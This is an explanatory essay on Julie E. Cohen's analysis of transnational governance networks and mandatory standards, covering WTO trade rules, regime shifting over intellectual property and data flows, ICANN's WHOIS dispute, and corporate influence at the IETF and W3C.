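# Julie E. Cohen on transnational governance networks and standard-setting in informational capitalism

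## Cohen's argument and the three kinds of governance it covers

Julie E. Cohen is an American legal scholar and professor of law and technology at Georgetown University Law Center who writes about privacy, surveillance, intellectual property, online platforms and the governance of communication networks. In *Between Truth and Power* (2019), she examines how legal institutions change as an economy comes to depend on the control of information. The seventh chapter, *Networks, Standards, and Transnational Governance Institutions*, compares three fields of cross-border rule-making: world trade, the transnational regulation of business, and internet governance. Cohen argues that all three share one emerging legal form, a network organized around a standard that participants have to follow, and that this form fits poorly with traditional ideas of the rule of law.

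### Law and informational capitalism

Cohen takes the term "informational capitalism" from the sociologist Manuel Castells. It means an economy in which profit and power come mainly from controlling information and its flows. Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal theorist who reviewed the book for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, quotes Cohen's fuller definition, in which market actors use knowledge, culture and networked technology to extract surplus value, including value that consumers would otherwise have kept. Patricia Aufderheide (2019) notes in the review *Julie E. Cohen, Between Truth and Power* that the term covers drug companies and agribusiness as well as Facebook, which helps explain why a book about information has a chapter on trade treaties.

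Cohen argues that the large platforms rose with the help of law, by using and reshaping legal rights. She rejects the common account that they grew up where law had not yet arrived. Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, published the same year, counts "lawlessness" among the reasons for Google's success. Amy Kapczynski, in *The Law of Informational Capitalism* (2020), sides with Cohen and gives the example of data and algorithms, which are formally nobody's property but which firms control much as if they owned them. According to Aufderheide, companies treated personal data as a public domain from which anyone could take, gathered it up, and then declared the result their own intellectual property. The internet's engineers contributed to this when their standards body standardized the cookie, the small file by which a website recognizes a returning visitor, so a technical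 specification partly served the function one would expect of a property rule.

Law also changes in the process. Cohen compares this to industrialization, when conflict over the harms of industry transformed the American legal system between the late nineteenth and mid-twentieth centuries. Conflicts over who owns information, and who is responsible for the damage its use causes, are now changing the law in different ways. The first part of the book covers the resulting rights and immunities. The second covers institutions, with chapters on courts, regulatory agencies, transnational governance (Chapter 7) and fundamental rights.

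In the introduction to that second part, Cohen names three things that shape how legal institutions develop. One is inheritance. Courts and agencies follow procedures that fix what they may hear and do, and these procedures rest on older liberal ideas about the proper limits of public power. An American court, for instance, may not investigate complaints on its own or give advisory opinions, and an agency may use its discretion only under delegated authority and subject to judicial review. People come to see such limits as part of what law is, which narrows the reforms they can imagine.

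Another is the advantage of repeat players. Cohen borrows the point from Marc Galanter, who argued in 1974 that the "haves" tend to come out ahead in litigation because a repeat player can "play for rules in addition to results". It can settle cases that might set a bad precedent and fight those that might set a good one. The repeat players of the informational economy include platform firms, data brokers, financial firms and the owners of large intellectual property portfolios. Existing entitlements reinforce their position, because courts and regulators tend to treat the current distribution of rights as the natural starting point.

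The last of the three is technical capability. Institutions adopt new information systems to do their existing work better, and the systems then change that work. Cohen argues that this change isn't neutral, because officials decide how to use the systems under the influence of managerialism, an ideology that prizes efficiency and brings market methods into government.

Most of Cohen's illustrations of these three influences come from American courts and agencies. The first influence must operate differently across borders, because there is no world legislature or world court of general jurisdiction whose habits could be passed on. People instead bring expectations formed in their own countries to transnational bodies, and Cohen spends much of Chapter 7 measuring the bodies against those expectations.

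Before the book appeared, Cohen adapted the chapter for an open-access volume from Cambridge University Press, under the title *Networks, Standards, and Network-and-Standard-Based Governance*. The thesis is the same in both. The abstract of the book's chapter puts more emphasis on the institutions' place within "larger assemblages for transnational legal ordering" and does not mention platforms. In the closing pages of the Cambridge version, Cohen considers whether the largest platforms have become something like sovereigns, but she does not discuss AI in that version.

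### World trade

For decades the main source of trade rules was the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a 1947 treaty under which governments lowered barriers to trade in goods. The Uruguay Round of negotiations (1986 to 1994) greatly expanded the scope of those rules. It created the World Trade Organization (WTO), which began work in 1995 and could judge disputes between members. It also produced GATS, an agreement on trade in services, and TRIPS, an agreement on intellectual property whose requirements include patent terms of at least twenty years. Two further agreements dealt with technical standardization, one covering technical barriers to trade and the other food safety and animal and plant health. Cohen credits these two with building momentum toward justifying trade rules on scientific, or at least scientific-looking, grounds.

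After that, negotiation among the whole membership slowed, and governments turned to bilateral agreements, whose terms shaped proposals for larger regional ones. Cohen writes that the multilateral process has "ground to a halt". This is slightly overstated, since WTO members concluded an agreement on customs procedures in 2013 and another on fisheries subsidies in 2022. Cohen's description of the WTO as a powerful enforcement body is more outdated. In December 2019 its Appellate Body lost the quorum it needs to hear cases because the United States had blocked new appointments, so a government that loses a dispute can now stall the ruling by appealing.

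The Cambridge chapter also misnames Cohen's example of a rival initiative, saying that a "Regional Coalition for Economic Participation" had begun an effort to negotiate a pan-Asian trade protocol. The correct name is the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP). Fifteen countries, including China, Japan and Australia, signed the agreement in November 2020, and it entered into force in January 2022. If anything, this supports Cohen's argument that the trade consensus led from Washington had started to fragment.

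Companies have long influenced national trade officials, and some newer agreements let them bring claims directly against states. Civil society groups have responded by building alliances across borders. Kapczynski thinks the book gives too little emphasis to how writing the rules of the informational economy into international agreements makes them harder for national majorities to change later.

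### Transnational business regulation

This is the least tidy of the three fields. Some arrangements begin with the United Nations and its agencies, often as partnerships with companies. In others, national regulators deal directly with their counterparts abroad. Central bankers and financial supervisors do this extensively, and data protection authorities do it on particular policy questions. Other arrangements bring officials together with trade associations or industry self-regulatory bodies. Some involve no government, as when multinational companies write codes of conduct for their suppliers, or when private associations in securities, insurance and accounting perform various governance functions in global finance. Much of the output is "soft law", norms that guide conduct but do not bind anyone as a treaty or statute would.

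Private interests gain influence even through a UN process created for other groups. In 1996, the UN adopted a consultative process to give civil society and other nongovernmental organizations a formal say in its policymaking. Cohen points out that organizations representing business have used it especially actively.

The idea that regulators govern through networks was familiar by 2019. Anne-Marie Slaughter (2004) had described a world order whose main actors are national government institutions instead of unitary states. An "increasingly dense lattice" of ties connects these institutions to one another and to supranational bodies. Slaughter presented these networks as a way to solve common problems. Cohen cites this work but differs from it in two ways. In her account, private bodies take part alongside public ones, and a shared standard holds each network together.

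### Internet governance

The best-known internet institutions are not organized around the representation of states. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an organization of technologists, maintains the basic standards for sending data across the internet. Its early members rejected "kings, presidents, and voting" in favour of "rough consensus and running code". Membership is still voluntary and members still decide by consensus, but the IETF now has more than a hundred working groups, with steering groups and advisory boards above them, and elaborate procedures for documents. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit corporation under California law, oversees the domain name system. It has set up formal channels for governments and civil society groups to express their views.

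The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency made up of states, handles standards for mobile telephony. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, coordinates standards for wireless connection. Universities, companies, research consortia and government bodies maintain the databases that match domain names to numerical addresses, under contracts with an authority that the US Department of Commerce oversaw for many years and that an affiliate of ICANN now runs. Technology companies participate nearly everywhere in this system through the engineers and policy staff who sit on its working groups and committees.

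### How private standards enter trade agreements

The three fields influence one another, most clearly when standards move from business regulation into trade law. Cohen observes that newer trade agreements with provisions on labour, the environment or corporate social responsibility often refer to standards written by private or public–private bodies. A group of firms and experts agrees on a code, which at first binds only those who choose to adopt it. Negotiators then cite the code in a treaty, and it becomes a benchmark for what governments may or should require. A company that helped draft the code has therefore influenced the treaty, including how far a country's own protective laws may go, without taking part in the negotiations.

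More generally, the Uruguay Round agreement on technical barriers to trade requires WTO members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist, unless the standard would be ineffective or unsuitable for a legitimate aim. A regulation that follows the standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, while one that departs from it is easier to challenge. Many of these standards come from the International Organization for Standardization, a non-governmental federation of national standards bodies whose technical committees draw heavily on industry. Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, treat product standards as instruments of governance.

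It is less certain how many of these standards are strictly private. One of the three studies that Cohen cites on their use in trade agreements concerns the norms of the International Labour Organization, a UN agency in which governments vote alongside employers and unions. A treaty that refers to those norms draws on the work of a public body with a long history of formal procedure rather than on an industry's code.

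### Networks and standards in the strict sense

The three fields differ in that states are the members of some institutions but not others, and some institutions are far more formal than the rest. In Cohen's account, though, all three work in similar ways. Each is a network, a form of organization in which hubs and nodes structure the flow of transactions and interactions. Each network forms around standards that make certain flows of trade or communication possible and set their terms. In all three fields, private economic power increasingly shapes the content of the standards. This is an empirical finding, and one could imagine a network with a mandatory standard where private power did not have this growing influence.

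Earlier scholars had seen parts of what Cohen describes. Scholars of transnational regulation studied the legitimacy of regulatory networks and the politics of technical standards, but paid less attention to how standards bind networks together. Writers on "code as law", such as Lawrence Lessig, saw that software can constrain people as firmly as a statute. They took this to show how code differs from law, so they did not look for a new type of legal institution.

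Cohen uses "standard" in a sense much closer to the engineer's than the lawyer's, to mean a specification that a participant either meets or fails to meet. In legal theory, a rule is precise and a standard is loose. "Do not exceed 50 kilometres an hour" is a rule, while "drive with reasonable care" is a standard that courts interpret case by case. The standards that matter most to Cohen's argument are mandated, either because law denies participants the authority to depart from them or because, as with the basic Internet Protocol, universal use leaves no practical alternative. In Cohen's account, a mandated standard brings hierarchy back into networks, which are reputed to be free of it, because everyone in the network must comply with the standard. The first of five problems Cohen identifies is how this hierarchy gives power to whoever controls the standard's content.

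The strict sense of "standard" fits some of the material better than the rest. A device that does not follow the Internet Protocol cannot exchange data over the internet, and a patent term of fifteen years plainly breaches TRIPS. But trade law also contains phrases such as "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination", which are standards in the lawyer's loose sense and which a tribunal must interpret. Cohen uses one label for both. A trade treaty is therefore most comparable to a communications protocol where it sets measurable minimums rather than terms open to argument.

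### Whether such institutions are law

Cohen calls the network built around a standard a "legal-institutional form", but whether it is legal is open to dispute. Two tests traditionally distinguish legal institutions from other sources of social order. The first is whether an institution's decisions connect to an authority that can make and enforce rules. The second is whether it follows regular procedures and honours the rule of law, the ideal that rules are public, reasoned, consistently applied and open to challenge before a body that can give a final answer. A "thin" version of this ideal requires only regularity and predictability. The "thick" version, which Cohen uses as the measure, also requires procedural fairness and justifications that the public can examine. These requirements separate law from a community, which answers only to itself, and from a market, whose penalties can seem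 arbitrary.

Transnational networks partly meet both tests. They produce rules that states and firms obey, often under threat of exclusion or trade sanctions, and many have detailed procedures. Yet their authority often does not come from a legislature, and their reasoning may be hard for outsiders to find or follow. Cohen finds it "too pat" to conclude, as some do, that their rules are not law at all. The familiar model of the rule of law, with published texts and courts that interpret them, developed when authority was communicated mainly in writing, a point she takes from Hildebrandt's earlier work on law and smart technologies. Since conditions have changed, the absence of the old forms cannot settle whether the networks' rules are law. Both the new institutions and the old concepts will have to adapt if the values behind the rule of law are to survive.

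This is a good reply to anyone who would disqualify ICANN for not looking like a court, but it doesn't show that ICANN makes law. If the tests are products of their time, failing them proves less than it seemed to, but an institution must still qualify as a lawmaker on some other ground. Cohen closes with a conditional claim that "if" these bodies represent an emergent form of law, their distance from rule-of-law ideals marks the start of a project of institutional design. Loosening the concepts is also risky, since a critic who revises the ideal to suit the institutions may have no standard left to judge them by. Cohen avoids this by keeping the values fixed and letting only the institutional forms vary.

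Other scholars have since looked for legal authority in governance networks too. In *Transnational networked authority*, Oren Perez (2022) describes a shift from governance through multilateral treaties to a mixed field of public, private and semi-public institutions, and treats legal authority as emerging from the network. Cohen places more of that authority in the standard. On either view, calling this governance "law" matters largely for practical reasons. People expect a lawmaker to publish its reasons, treat like cases alike and hear appeals, which they do not usually expect of a private club or a technical committee.

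## How mandatory standards carry power across borders

Cohen writes that in networked governance, "power interprets regulatory resistance as damage and routes around it". She is reversing a line she uses as an epigraph, "the Net interprets censorship as damage and routes around it", which *Time* magazine quoted in 1993 from John Gilmore, a co-founder of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation. When a link in the internet fails, routers send data along another path, and Gilmore expected messages to get around government blocks in the same way.

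Cohen accepts that even a very powerful hub cannot stop information from passing through other nodes. But this flexibility helps a government get past a stalled negotiation, or a company avoid a strict local law, more reliably than it helps dissidents. The first three of Cohen's five problems concern who controls a mandatory standard, how anyone can change it, and who can get away with ignoring it.

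### Unchecked authority

The first problem starts from why outsiders accept a standard. David Singh Grewal, a legal and political theorist, calls the pull of a widely used standard "network power". Each new user makes the standard more useful to the next and its rivals less valuable. In a review of Grewal's *Network Power*, Stefano Guzzini (2009) explains that one standard crowds out the others when it is open to newcomers but neither flexible nor easily compatible with the alternatives. Grewal describes joining as free but not voluntary, because people choose the standard but would be at too great a disadvantage if they stayed outside it.

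A standard can spread without anyone being in charge. People learn English for work, for example, even though no government writes its grammar. In the networks Cohen describes, however, a hub has disproportionate control over what the standard requires, so its preferences reach everyone who joined for other reasons. A legal mandate increases the hub's power because members can't ignore the parts of the standard they dislike.

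For example, in 1995 a government that wanted better access for its textile exports had to accept the WTO's main agreements as a package. The package included TRIPS, which contained patent rules that American, European and Japanese companies had lobbied for. Those rules were both a condition of membership and the policy the companies wanted, which is what Cohen means by "the policy is the standard and vice versa". By contrast, a company that controls the shape of an electrical plug may profit from it but gains no say over its customers' politics.

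In *A Network Theory of Power*, Castells (2011) distinguishes four kinds of power, and Cohen uses two of them. Network power works through "the imposition of the rules of inclusion". Network-making power is the ability to set a network's goals or connect it to other networks. Cohen leaves out networking power, which members have over those they exclude, and networked power, which some members have over others. The omission matters because a dominant state often gets its way in trade by threatening exclusion, which differs from attracting members with a useful standard.

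Cohen argues that in the second half of the twentieth century these dynamics produced "US policy hegemony" in world trade and business regulation, citing John Braithwaite and Peter Drahos's *Global Business Regulation* (2000). Jane K. Winn (2009) provides further evidence from information technology in *Globalization and Standards*, citing a 2008 European survey of 240 technical standards consortia and forums, more than 90% of which had roots in the United States. Winn argues that their success may export American models of regulation, partly because the consortia focus on commercial questions and leave social ones aside. But these standards spread mainly because companies chose them, so the example is evidence of American influence but not of the role Cohen gives to legal mandates.

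In other areas the claim is too broad. Büthe and Mattli argue that European companies have the advantage in the main international bodies for product standards because Europe's national standards organizations are better coordinated. Most countries also require or allow companies to use accounting standards set by a board in London, but the United States has never adopted them for its own companies.

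Cohen treats the internet as a more complicated case. American observers tend to think that its unusual institutions spared it the worst of US dominance. Cohen replies that US technology firms have great influence in these institutions, and that private-sector leadership was itself a long-standing American preference. Cohen therefore finds it unsurprising that ICANN and the IETF have handled privacy, censorship, copyright and security largely in line with American information law. In at least one significant exception, the IETF declared mass monitoring an attack that protocol designers should work against. It did so in 2014, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. The declaration went against the interests of US intelligence agencies but suited American companies that needed to regain their customers' trust. American firms and the American government can therefore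 have opposing influences on standards.

### Regulatory arbitrage

A hub's control would matter less if others could easily replace the standard, as they sometimes can in ordinary markets. Cohen borrows the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian's distinction between evolution, in which a new version still works with the old one, and revolution, in which it doesn't. A standards war may follow when companies back successors that are incompatible with each other, as with the Blu-ray and HD DVD video discs.

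Change is harder when the standard is mandatory. Members can usually go beyond it, but they can't fall below it unless the others agree to be lenient. Under TRIPS, for example, members can protect intellectual property more strongly than the agreement requires, but not less. Overturning a mandatory standard takes either a state confident enough to risk a trade war or a diplomatic crisis, or a shock that changes everyone's mind, as the 2008 financial crisis did for the rules on bank capital.

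The remaining option is to go around the standard. Web browsers made Microsoft Windows less important without replacing it, because developers could reach users through the browser instead. Cohen argues that governments and companies do something similar with neighbouring sets of rules, and calls the resulting struggles legal standards wars. A common tactic is regime shifting, or moving a dispute to another forum whose rules or membership favour one's side. Helfer (2009), in *Regime Shifting in the International Intellectual Property System*, connects the tactic to the complexity of a field with many overlapping institutions.

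Intellectual property is Cohen's main example. TRIPS was already the product of regime shifting. In the 1980s the United States and its allies moved negotiations on intellectual property from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, to trade talks, where they could offer market access in return for stronger rights. After 1995 developing countries resisted further extensions of these rights at the WTO, and in 2001 they obtained a declaration confirming that governments could license the production of patented medicines without the patent holder's consent.

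American negotiators therefore turned to willing partners elsewhere. US agreements with Singapore, Chile and Australia, signed in 2003 and 2004, require patents to be extended beyond the TRIPS term when a medicine's approval process uses up part of that term. Under the most-favoured-nation clause in TRIPS, a member that gives stronger protection to one country's nationals must, with few exceptions, give it to the nationals of all other members. A concession to the United States therefore also benefited European and Japanese drug companies, and gave later negotiations a higher starting point.

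Developing countries responded at WIPO, where Argentina and Brazil proposed a "Development Agenda" in 2004 and the General Assembly adopted it in 2007, according to a timeline by WIPO (2025). Its 45 recommendations cover matters such as technical assistance, the public domain and the use of "flexibilities", the exceptions that international agreements allow. Cohen writes that the effort had "only temporary success" because developed countries "returned to WIPO in force". The one article Cohen cites for this dates from 2004, so it can't show what happened after the agenda was adopted.

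Later evidence supports Cohen in part. South Centre's *The WIPO Development Agenda* (2025), a brief from an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, credits the agenda with helping bring about two treaties. One gives blind and visually impaired people better access to books, and the other covers genetic resources and traditional knowledge. WIPO's development committee has approved 62 projects, but none would help countries use flexibilities to gain access to protected technologies. The projects' total budget is less than a tenth of what WIPO spends on development cooperation.

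Third World Network's *WIPO* (2026) reports that at WIPO's assemblies in July 2026, Brazil said the agenda's promise was still largely unfulfilled. Germany, speaking for the developed countries, complained that a British project against counterfeit goods had again failed to win approval. Both publishers advocate for developing countries, but even they describe a stalemate more than a defeat. The stalemate favours developed countries chiefly because the stronger terms in bilateral agreements remain in force.

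The American strategy had limits too. In 2017 the United States withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a large regional agreement. The other eleven countries went ahead without it and suspended many of the intellectual property provisions that American negotiators had obtained, but they kept the clause on free data flows.

### The contest over cross-border data

Another legal standards war concerns personal data. EU law allows companies to send it abroad only under certain conditions, for instance when the European Commission has decided that the destination country protects it adequately. The EU has worked to export this approach. US platform firms and others who wanted freer transfers turned to trade agreements, especially with Asian countries. A typical clause requires each country to allow transfers for business purposes, and permits restrictions only if they serve a legitimate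 public aim and go no further than necessary. A government then has to justify its privacy law as an exception under trade law. Cohen notes that privacy groups struggled to respond because they had traditionally not focused on trade or Asia.

Cohen also writes that even European data protection authorities had "largely acquiesced" in ICANN's failure to protect the personal information in WHOIS, the directory of who has registered each internet domain name. Her account was out of date by the time the book appeared. Years of letters from regulators had not persuaded ICANN to change WHOIS, but the prospect of fines under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did. In May 2018, days before the GDPR began to apply, ICANN adopted an emergency rule under which registrars hide most personal details from the public.

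Countries have also been able to join both sides. Japan belongs to the Trans-Pacific agreement, which has a free-flow clause. It obtained an EU adequacy decision in January 2019 and signed a digital trade agreement with the United States that October. In 2024, rules on free data flows between Japan and the EU took effect as part of their trade agreement. Grewal's condition that a dominant standard be incompatible with its rivals is not met here, which helps explain why neither approach has eliminated the other.

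The EU and the United States have never settled the matter. The EU's highest court struck down arrangements for transatlantic data transfers in 2015 and again in 2020, and a third took effect in 2023. Cohen argues that this kind of instability conflicts with the rule of law. Within a country, some institution can hear the arguments and then say what the law is. Transnational governance, she writes, instead combines "frustrating path dependence" with "a destabilizing failure of finality". Both complaints can hold because they largely concern different parties. A country with few alternatives is stuck with the standard, while one with many partners can keep reopening the question.

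### The authoritarian end run

Cohen describes the third problem as a moral hazard, in which someone misbehaves because others will bear the consequences. Members of a trading network benefit from one another's participation, so punishing one member also hurts those who punish it. Members are therefore tempted to overlook violations, especially ones that look purely domestic. Cohen observes that developed countries have long played down poor labour practices, restrictions on religion and the press, and some forms of discrimination against women. In an authoritarian end run, a government uses this tolerance to enjoy the gains of open trade while evading obligations that would loosen its political control.

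In a WTO case decided in 2009, the United States successfully challenged Chinese restrictions on who could import foreign publications and audiovisual products, but it did not challenge the censorship of their content. It even proposed that the Chinese government carry out all content review itself, and the Appellate Body accepted this as a reasonable alternative.

China is Cohen's main case. In the short term, the end run lets states shirk when they cannot or do not want to start a standards war. In the longer term, it becomes a use of network-making power, because a large enough state can set up its own network on different terms. Cohen points to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and to the spread of Chinese technology firms across Asia, Africa and the Middle East. Huawei and Xiaomi sell equipment there, and other firms offer mobile payments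 and credit to people who want modern services. Some governments are also drawn to these firms because they are relatively willing to help with filtering and surveillance. Cohen borrows the phrase "Red Stack" for the resulting communications infrastructure, which adds separation and control on top of the basic internet protocols.

China's strategy has mixed effects on the rule of law. Joining the WTO led China to modernize its courts and other formal institutions, and its strategy keeps authority with the state at a time when many worry that states are losing it. But these developments support only a thin version of the rule of law, and Chinese internet policy works against transparency and open challenge.

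The word "authoritarian" makes the problem sound narrower than it is. Antigua and Barbuda won a WTO case in 2005 against American restrictions on online gambling. It later obtained permission to retaliate, but it was far too small to put much pressure on the United States, which kept the restrictions. The size of a country's market seems to explain its impunity better than its political system does, though the political system helps to explain which obligations the government wants to escape.

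China's impunity has also declined since Cohen wrote. The United States imposed broad tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018 and restricted exports to Huawei in 2019. But these measures responded to complaints about trade, technology and security, so they are consistent with a narrower claim that trading partners rarely punish China for political control at home.

The evidence on alternative networks is mixed. According to the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), Chinese and Russian proposals for more state control of the internet have met stiff opposition in governance bodies and at standard-setting conferences. The political scientist Alexander Cooley argues that many organizations once associated with liberal governance now serve illiberal policies, a different route from shirking or building a separate network.

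### American policy since 2023

On 25 October 2023 the Office of the US Trade Representative withdrew its support for proposals on data flows, data localization and source code in WTO talks on electronic commerce. The United States had itself put forward proposals on these issues, according to *USTR Reverses Course on WTO Digital Trade Talks* (2023), an alert from the law firm Wiley. South Centre (2023) describes the country as a leading advocate of a global digital trade agreement. Congress had approved the same objectives by 385 votes to 41 in the House and 89 to 10 in the Senate, according to CSIS's *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows*. The Office said it withdrew its support to leave "policy space" for domestic debates about regulation.

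This fits poorly with Cohen's model, which gives little reason to expect a hub to abandon a standard that serves its largest firms. The model treats the United States largely as one actor with stable interests, but officials who wanted to regulate technology companies at home had come to see the trade rules as an obstacle. But the free-flow clauses in earlier agreements stayed in force, as one would expect if mandatory standards are hard to undo.

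The WTO talks continued, and in July 2024 negotiators settled on a text that did not guarantee free data flows. The resulting agreement covers 67 WTO members, Ziegler (2026) reports in *WTO*, and Switzerland opened a consultation on it in October 2026. By then the United States had joined Brazil, India and Pakistan in questioning the agreement's status at the WTO, while China and Singapore defended the interim arrangements, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). China's position contradicts a simple story of American hegemony and Chinese evasion, but it is also convenient for China, because the agreement leaves its controls on data alone.

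In 2025 the United States began to put more direct pressure on foreign digital rules. In February President Trump threatened tariffs in response to digital services taxes and to regulations such as the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts the conduct of the largest platforms. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June, days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. In July Indonesia agreed to recognize the United States as a country with adequate data protection. This fits Cohen's account of regime shifting, because trade negotiators settled a question that data protection officials would normally decide.

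But the United States used different means from those in Cohen's model. It threatened to restrict access to its market, which is closer to Castells's networking power than to the pull of a common standard, and it negotiated different terms with each country. This power also had some legal limits. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court held that the emergency-powers law behind many of the tariffs did not authorize them, and the administration turned to other trade laws.

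### The European Union as a rival hub

In a 2012 article and a 2020 book, the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the EU's influence on rules abroad the "Brussels effect". A company that sells in the EU has to follow EU rules there. If offering separate versions of a product or service in different markets is impractical or expensive, the company may follow those rules everywhere. It may then lobby its own government to adopt them, so that domestic competitors face the same costs. Bradford argues that the effect requires a large market, the capacity and will to regulate strictly, a regulatory target that cannot easily move away (such as consumers), and company conduct that is hard to divide between markets.

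Much of the Brussels effect fits Cohen's model, since access to a large market attracts participants, the EU controls the content of the rules, and a legal mandate makes them binding. However, it doesn't require a treaty or a shared institution, and it favours the strictest major regulator, whereas Cohen expects rules that favour free flows. It therefore supports her general claim about mandatory standards but weakens her historical claim about the United States, at least for privacy and consumer protection. In *Digital Empires* (2023), Bradford describes a contest among American, Chinese and European models of regulation. Cohen's concepts can accommodate this contest, since any sufficiently powerful state may have network-making power.

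How well the EU can withstand American pressure is still uncertain. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act despite Trump's threats. That November it proposed loosening parts of the GDPR, arguing mainly that simpler rules would make European companies more competitive. If the EU relaxed the GDPR, a company that follows it worldwide because it is the strictest major privacy law would have less to do everywhere, including in countries that had no vote on the change.

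## Why Cohen finds these arrangements hard to hold to account

Cohen's fourth problem is public accountability. For example, people outside the EU cannot vote out the legislators who amend the GDPR, even when an amendment changes how companies treat their data. The fifth problem concerns the technical language of transnational rules. Cohen then asks whether the largest platforms have begun to govern in their own right.

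Cohen considers two ways of holding rule-makers to account and thinks both work badly across borders. The first is delegation, in which the public entrusts power to officials and can remove them, directly or through a legislature, if they misuse it. The second is direct participation, in which the people affected help to write the rules.

### Delegation in trade policy

Cohen argues that American trade negotiators answer more in practice to the industries concerned than to the president, to whom they formally answer and who answers to Congress and the voters. Company representatives sit on advisory committees that can see confidential negotiating texts, and the Trade Act of 1974 lets the government close the committees' meetings and withhold their papers. Congress then votes under "fast-track" rules, which set deadlines and forbid amendments, so a legislator who objects to one chapter can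 only vote for or against the whole agreement. Cohen calls the fast-track rules new, but they date from the same act, and the latest version lapsed in July 2021.

Fast track still leaves Congress some leverage, because Congress must approve the final agreement. In December 2019 House Democrats made their support for NAFTA's replacement conditional on changes, and won the removal of a clause the drug industry had wanted, which guaranteed ten years of market exclusivity for biologic medicines. But the president's opponents controlled the House at the time. The Trump administration concluded its 2025 tariff deals without asking Congress to vote on them, which is a more basic failure of delegation than the one Cohen describes.

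Cohen adds that courts tend to leave trade policy to the political branches. The case she cites, *Golan v. Holder* (2012), is a poor example because the Supreme Court did review the law at issue, which restored copyright in some foreign works to meet treaty obligations. The Court upheld the law, deferring to Congress on how to comply. NAFTA provides better evidence. In 1993 a federal appeals court rejected the consumer group Public Citizen's demand for an environmental impact statement on the agreement, and in 2001 another declined to decide whether NAFTA should have gone to the Senate as a treaty. The Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling is a counterexample, but importers who had paid the tariffs helped bring that challenge. Someone who merely objects to a trade agreement's contents has a much harder time getting into court.

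The best defence of delegation concerns networks of officials who deal directly with their foreign counterparts. Slaughter (2004), in *Disaggregated Sovereignty*, argues that these are more accountable than mixed public–private networks, because their members either hold elected office or owe their jobs to people who do. In mixed networks, she writes, it is "never clear who is exercising power on behalf of whom". She proposes that officials treat cross-border work as an ordinary part of their job, open to the same domestic scrutiny as the rest. Networks would publish their activities online, and legislators would form their own networks, as some did in 2000 to monitor the World Bank.

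Slaughter also concedes that regulators with a shared professional outlook may mistake political trade-offs for technical ones, that greater openness may mainly help organized interests, and that a weak country may be ignored even after it joins a network. In *A New World Order*, Slaughter (2004) describes how the US Securities and Exchange Commission signs cooperation agreements with foreign regulators. When a regulator lacks the legal power to copy American practice, the Commission generally asks it to obtain legislation. A parliament that passes the law has acted properly, but the request came from a foreign agency that its voters cannot hold to account. For such cases Slaughter proposes "global deliberative equality", under which any country that meets a network's published criteria may join and help set its agenda. However, this would be an informal norm that a dominant regulator could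 ignore.

### ICANN and the WHOIS dispute

Cohen thinks delegation works "somewhat better" in internet governance. California law gives ICANN duties of transparency and representation, which have had real effects. In 2000, internet users elected five of ICANN's directors, including Karl Auerbach, one of its critics. When ICANN restricted Auerbach's access to corporate records, a California court ordered it to let him see them. In 2020, the state's attorney general urged ICANN to reject the sale of the .org registry to a private equity firm, and ICANN rejected it two weeks later. This oversight is useful, but it makes a global institution answerable to the officials of one American state.

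By 2002 ICANN was abolishing the elections. Milton Mueller, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology who took part in these disputes, told Hendrix (2025), in *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*, that the other directors isolated the elected critics. For years afterwards, he said, ICANN offered working groups, comment periods and advisory committees in place of real accountability.

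Cohen argues that this kind of stakeholder process favoured well-funded trademark owners, as its designers intended. About a year after its founding, ICANN adopted a policy that lets a trademark owner ask a private panel to cancel or transfer a domain name. Anyone who registers a .com address has to accept this policy, which makes the policy a mandated standard in Cohen's sense.

The process later also favoured people who wanted WHOIS data. ICANN's contracts required registrars to publish each domain registrant's name, postal address, email address and telephone number. Trademark lawyers used the directory to find infringers, and police and security researchers used it to trace fraud, but it was also open to spammers and stalkers. Cohen's charge that ICANN failed to protect these details was accurate until the emergency rule of 2018.

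ICANN gave way only in part. On the day the GDPR took effect, it sued a German registrar that had stopped collecting some of the contact details, but the German courts refused to order the registrar to resume. In late 2023 ICANN opened a pilot service that lets police, trademark owners and others request hidden data, although registrars decide whether to release it. A permanent policy replaced the emergency rule in August 2025.

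Privacy advocates had argued for such a change inside ICANN for well over a decade before the GDPR forced it. The delay supports Cohen's low opinion of ICANN's internal process. But the change also shows a regional law altering a global standard, which is some evidence against the broader claim that power bypasses local regulation.

### Open participation in the IETF and the W3C

Cohen describes participation in IETF working groups as "heavily corporatized", even though anyone may join and participants speak for themselves rather than for an employer or a government. Direct participation should avoid the problem of unfaithful delegates, but regular participants usually work for technology companies, which can pay for their time and travel. Newcomers also need specialist knowledge, good English and some familiarity with the group's habits.

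Cohen makes a similar point about the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains the main standards for web pages. Its fees vary by type of member, and Cohen writes that large technology corporations pay the most and have corresponding influence. But each member has one vote whatever it pays, so fees and influence are less closely linked than this suggests.

A more important source of influence is control over the products that implement a standard, as a 2017 dispute over copy protection shows. Netflix, Google and Microsoft backed a standard for playing encrypted video in browsers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation wanted members to promise not to sue security researchers who examined such systems. Members voted 108 to 57 to publish the standard without that promise, and the foundation resigned. The companies that made the leading browsers had already built the feature, so losing the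 vote would have affected them little.

Companies do lose at the IETF. In 2016 a group representing large American financial firms asked it to keep an older method of exchanging keys in the next version of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Banks relied on this method to inspect data on their own networks. The request came after years of work on the new version, and the working group refused it. ETSI, a European standards body, later published a variant that allowed such inspection. The banks had enough resources to find another forum, but they had missed the period when they might have changed the main standard.

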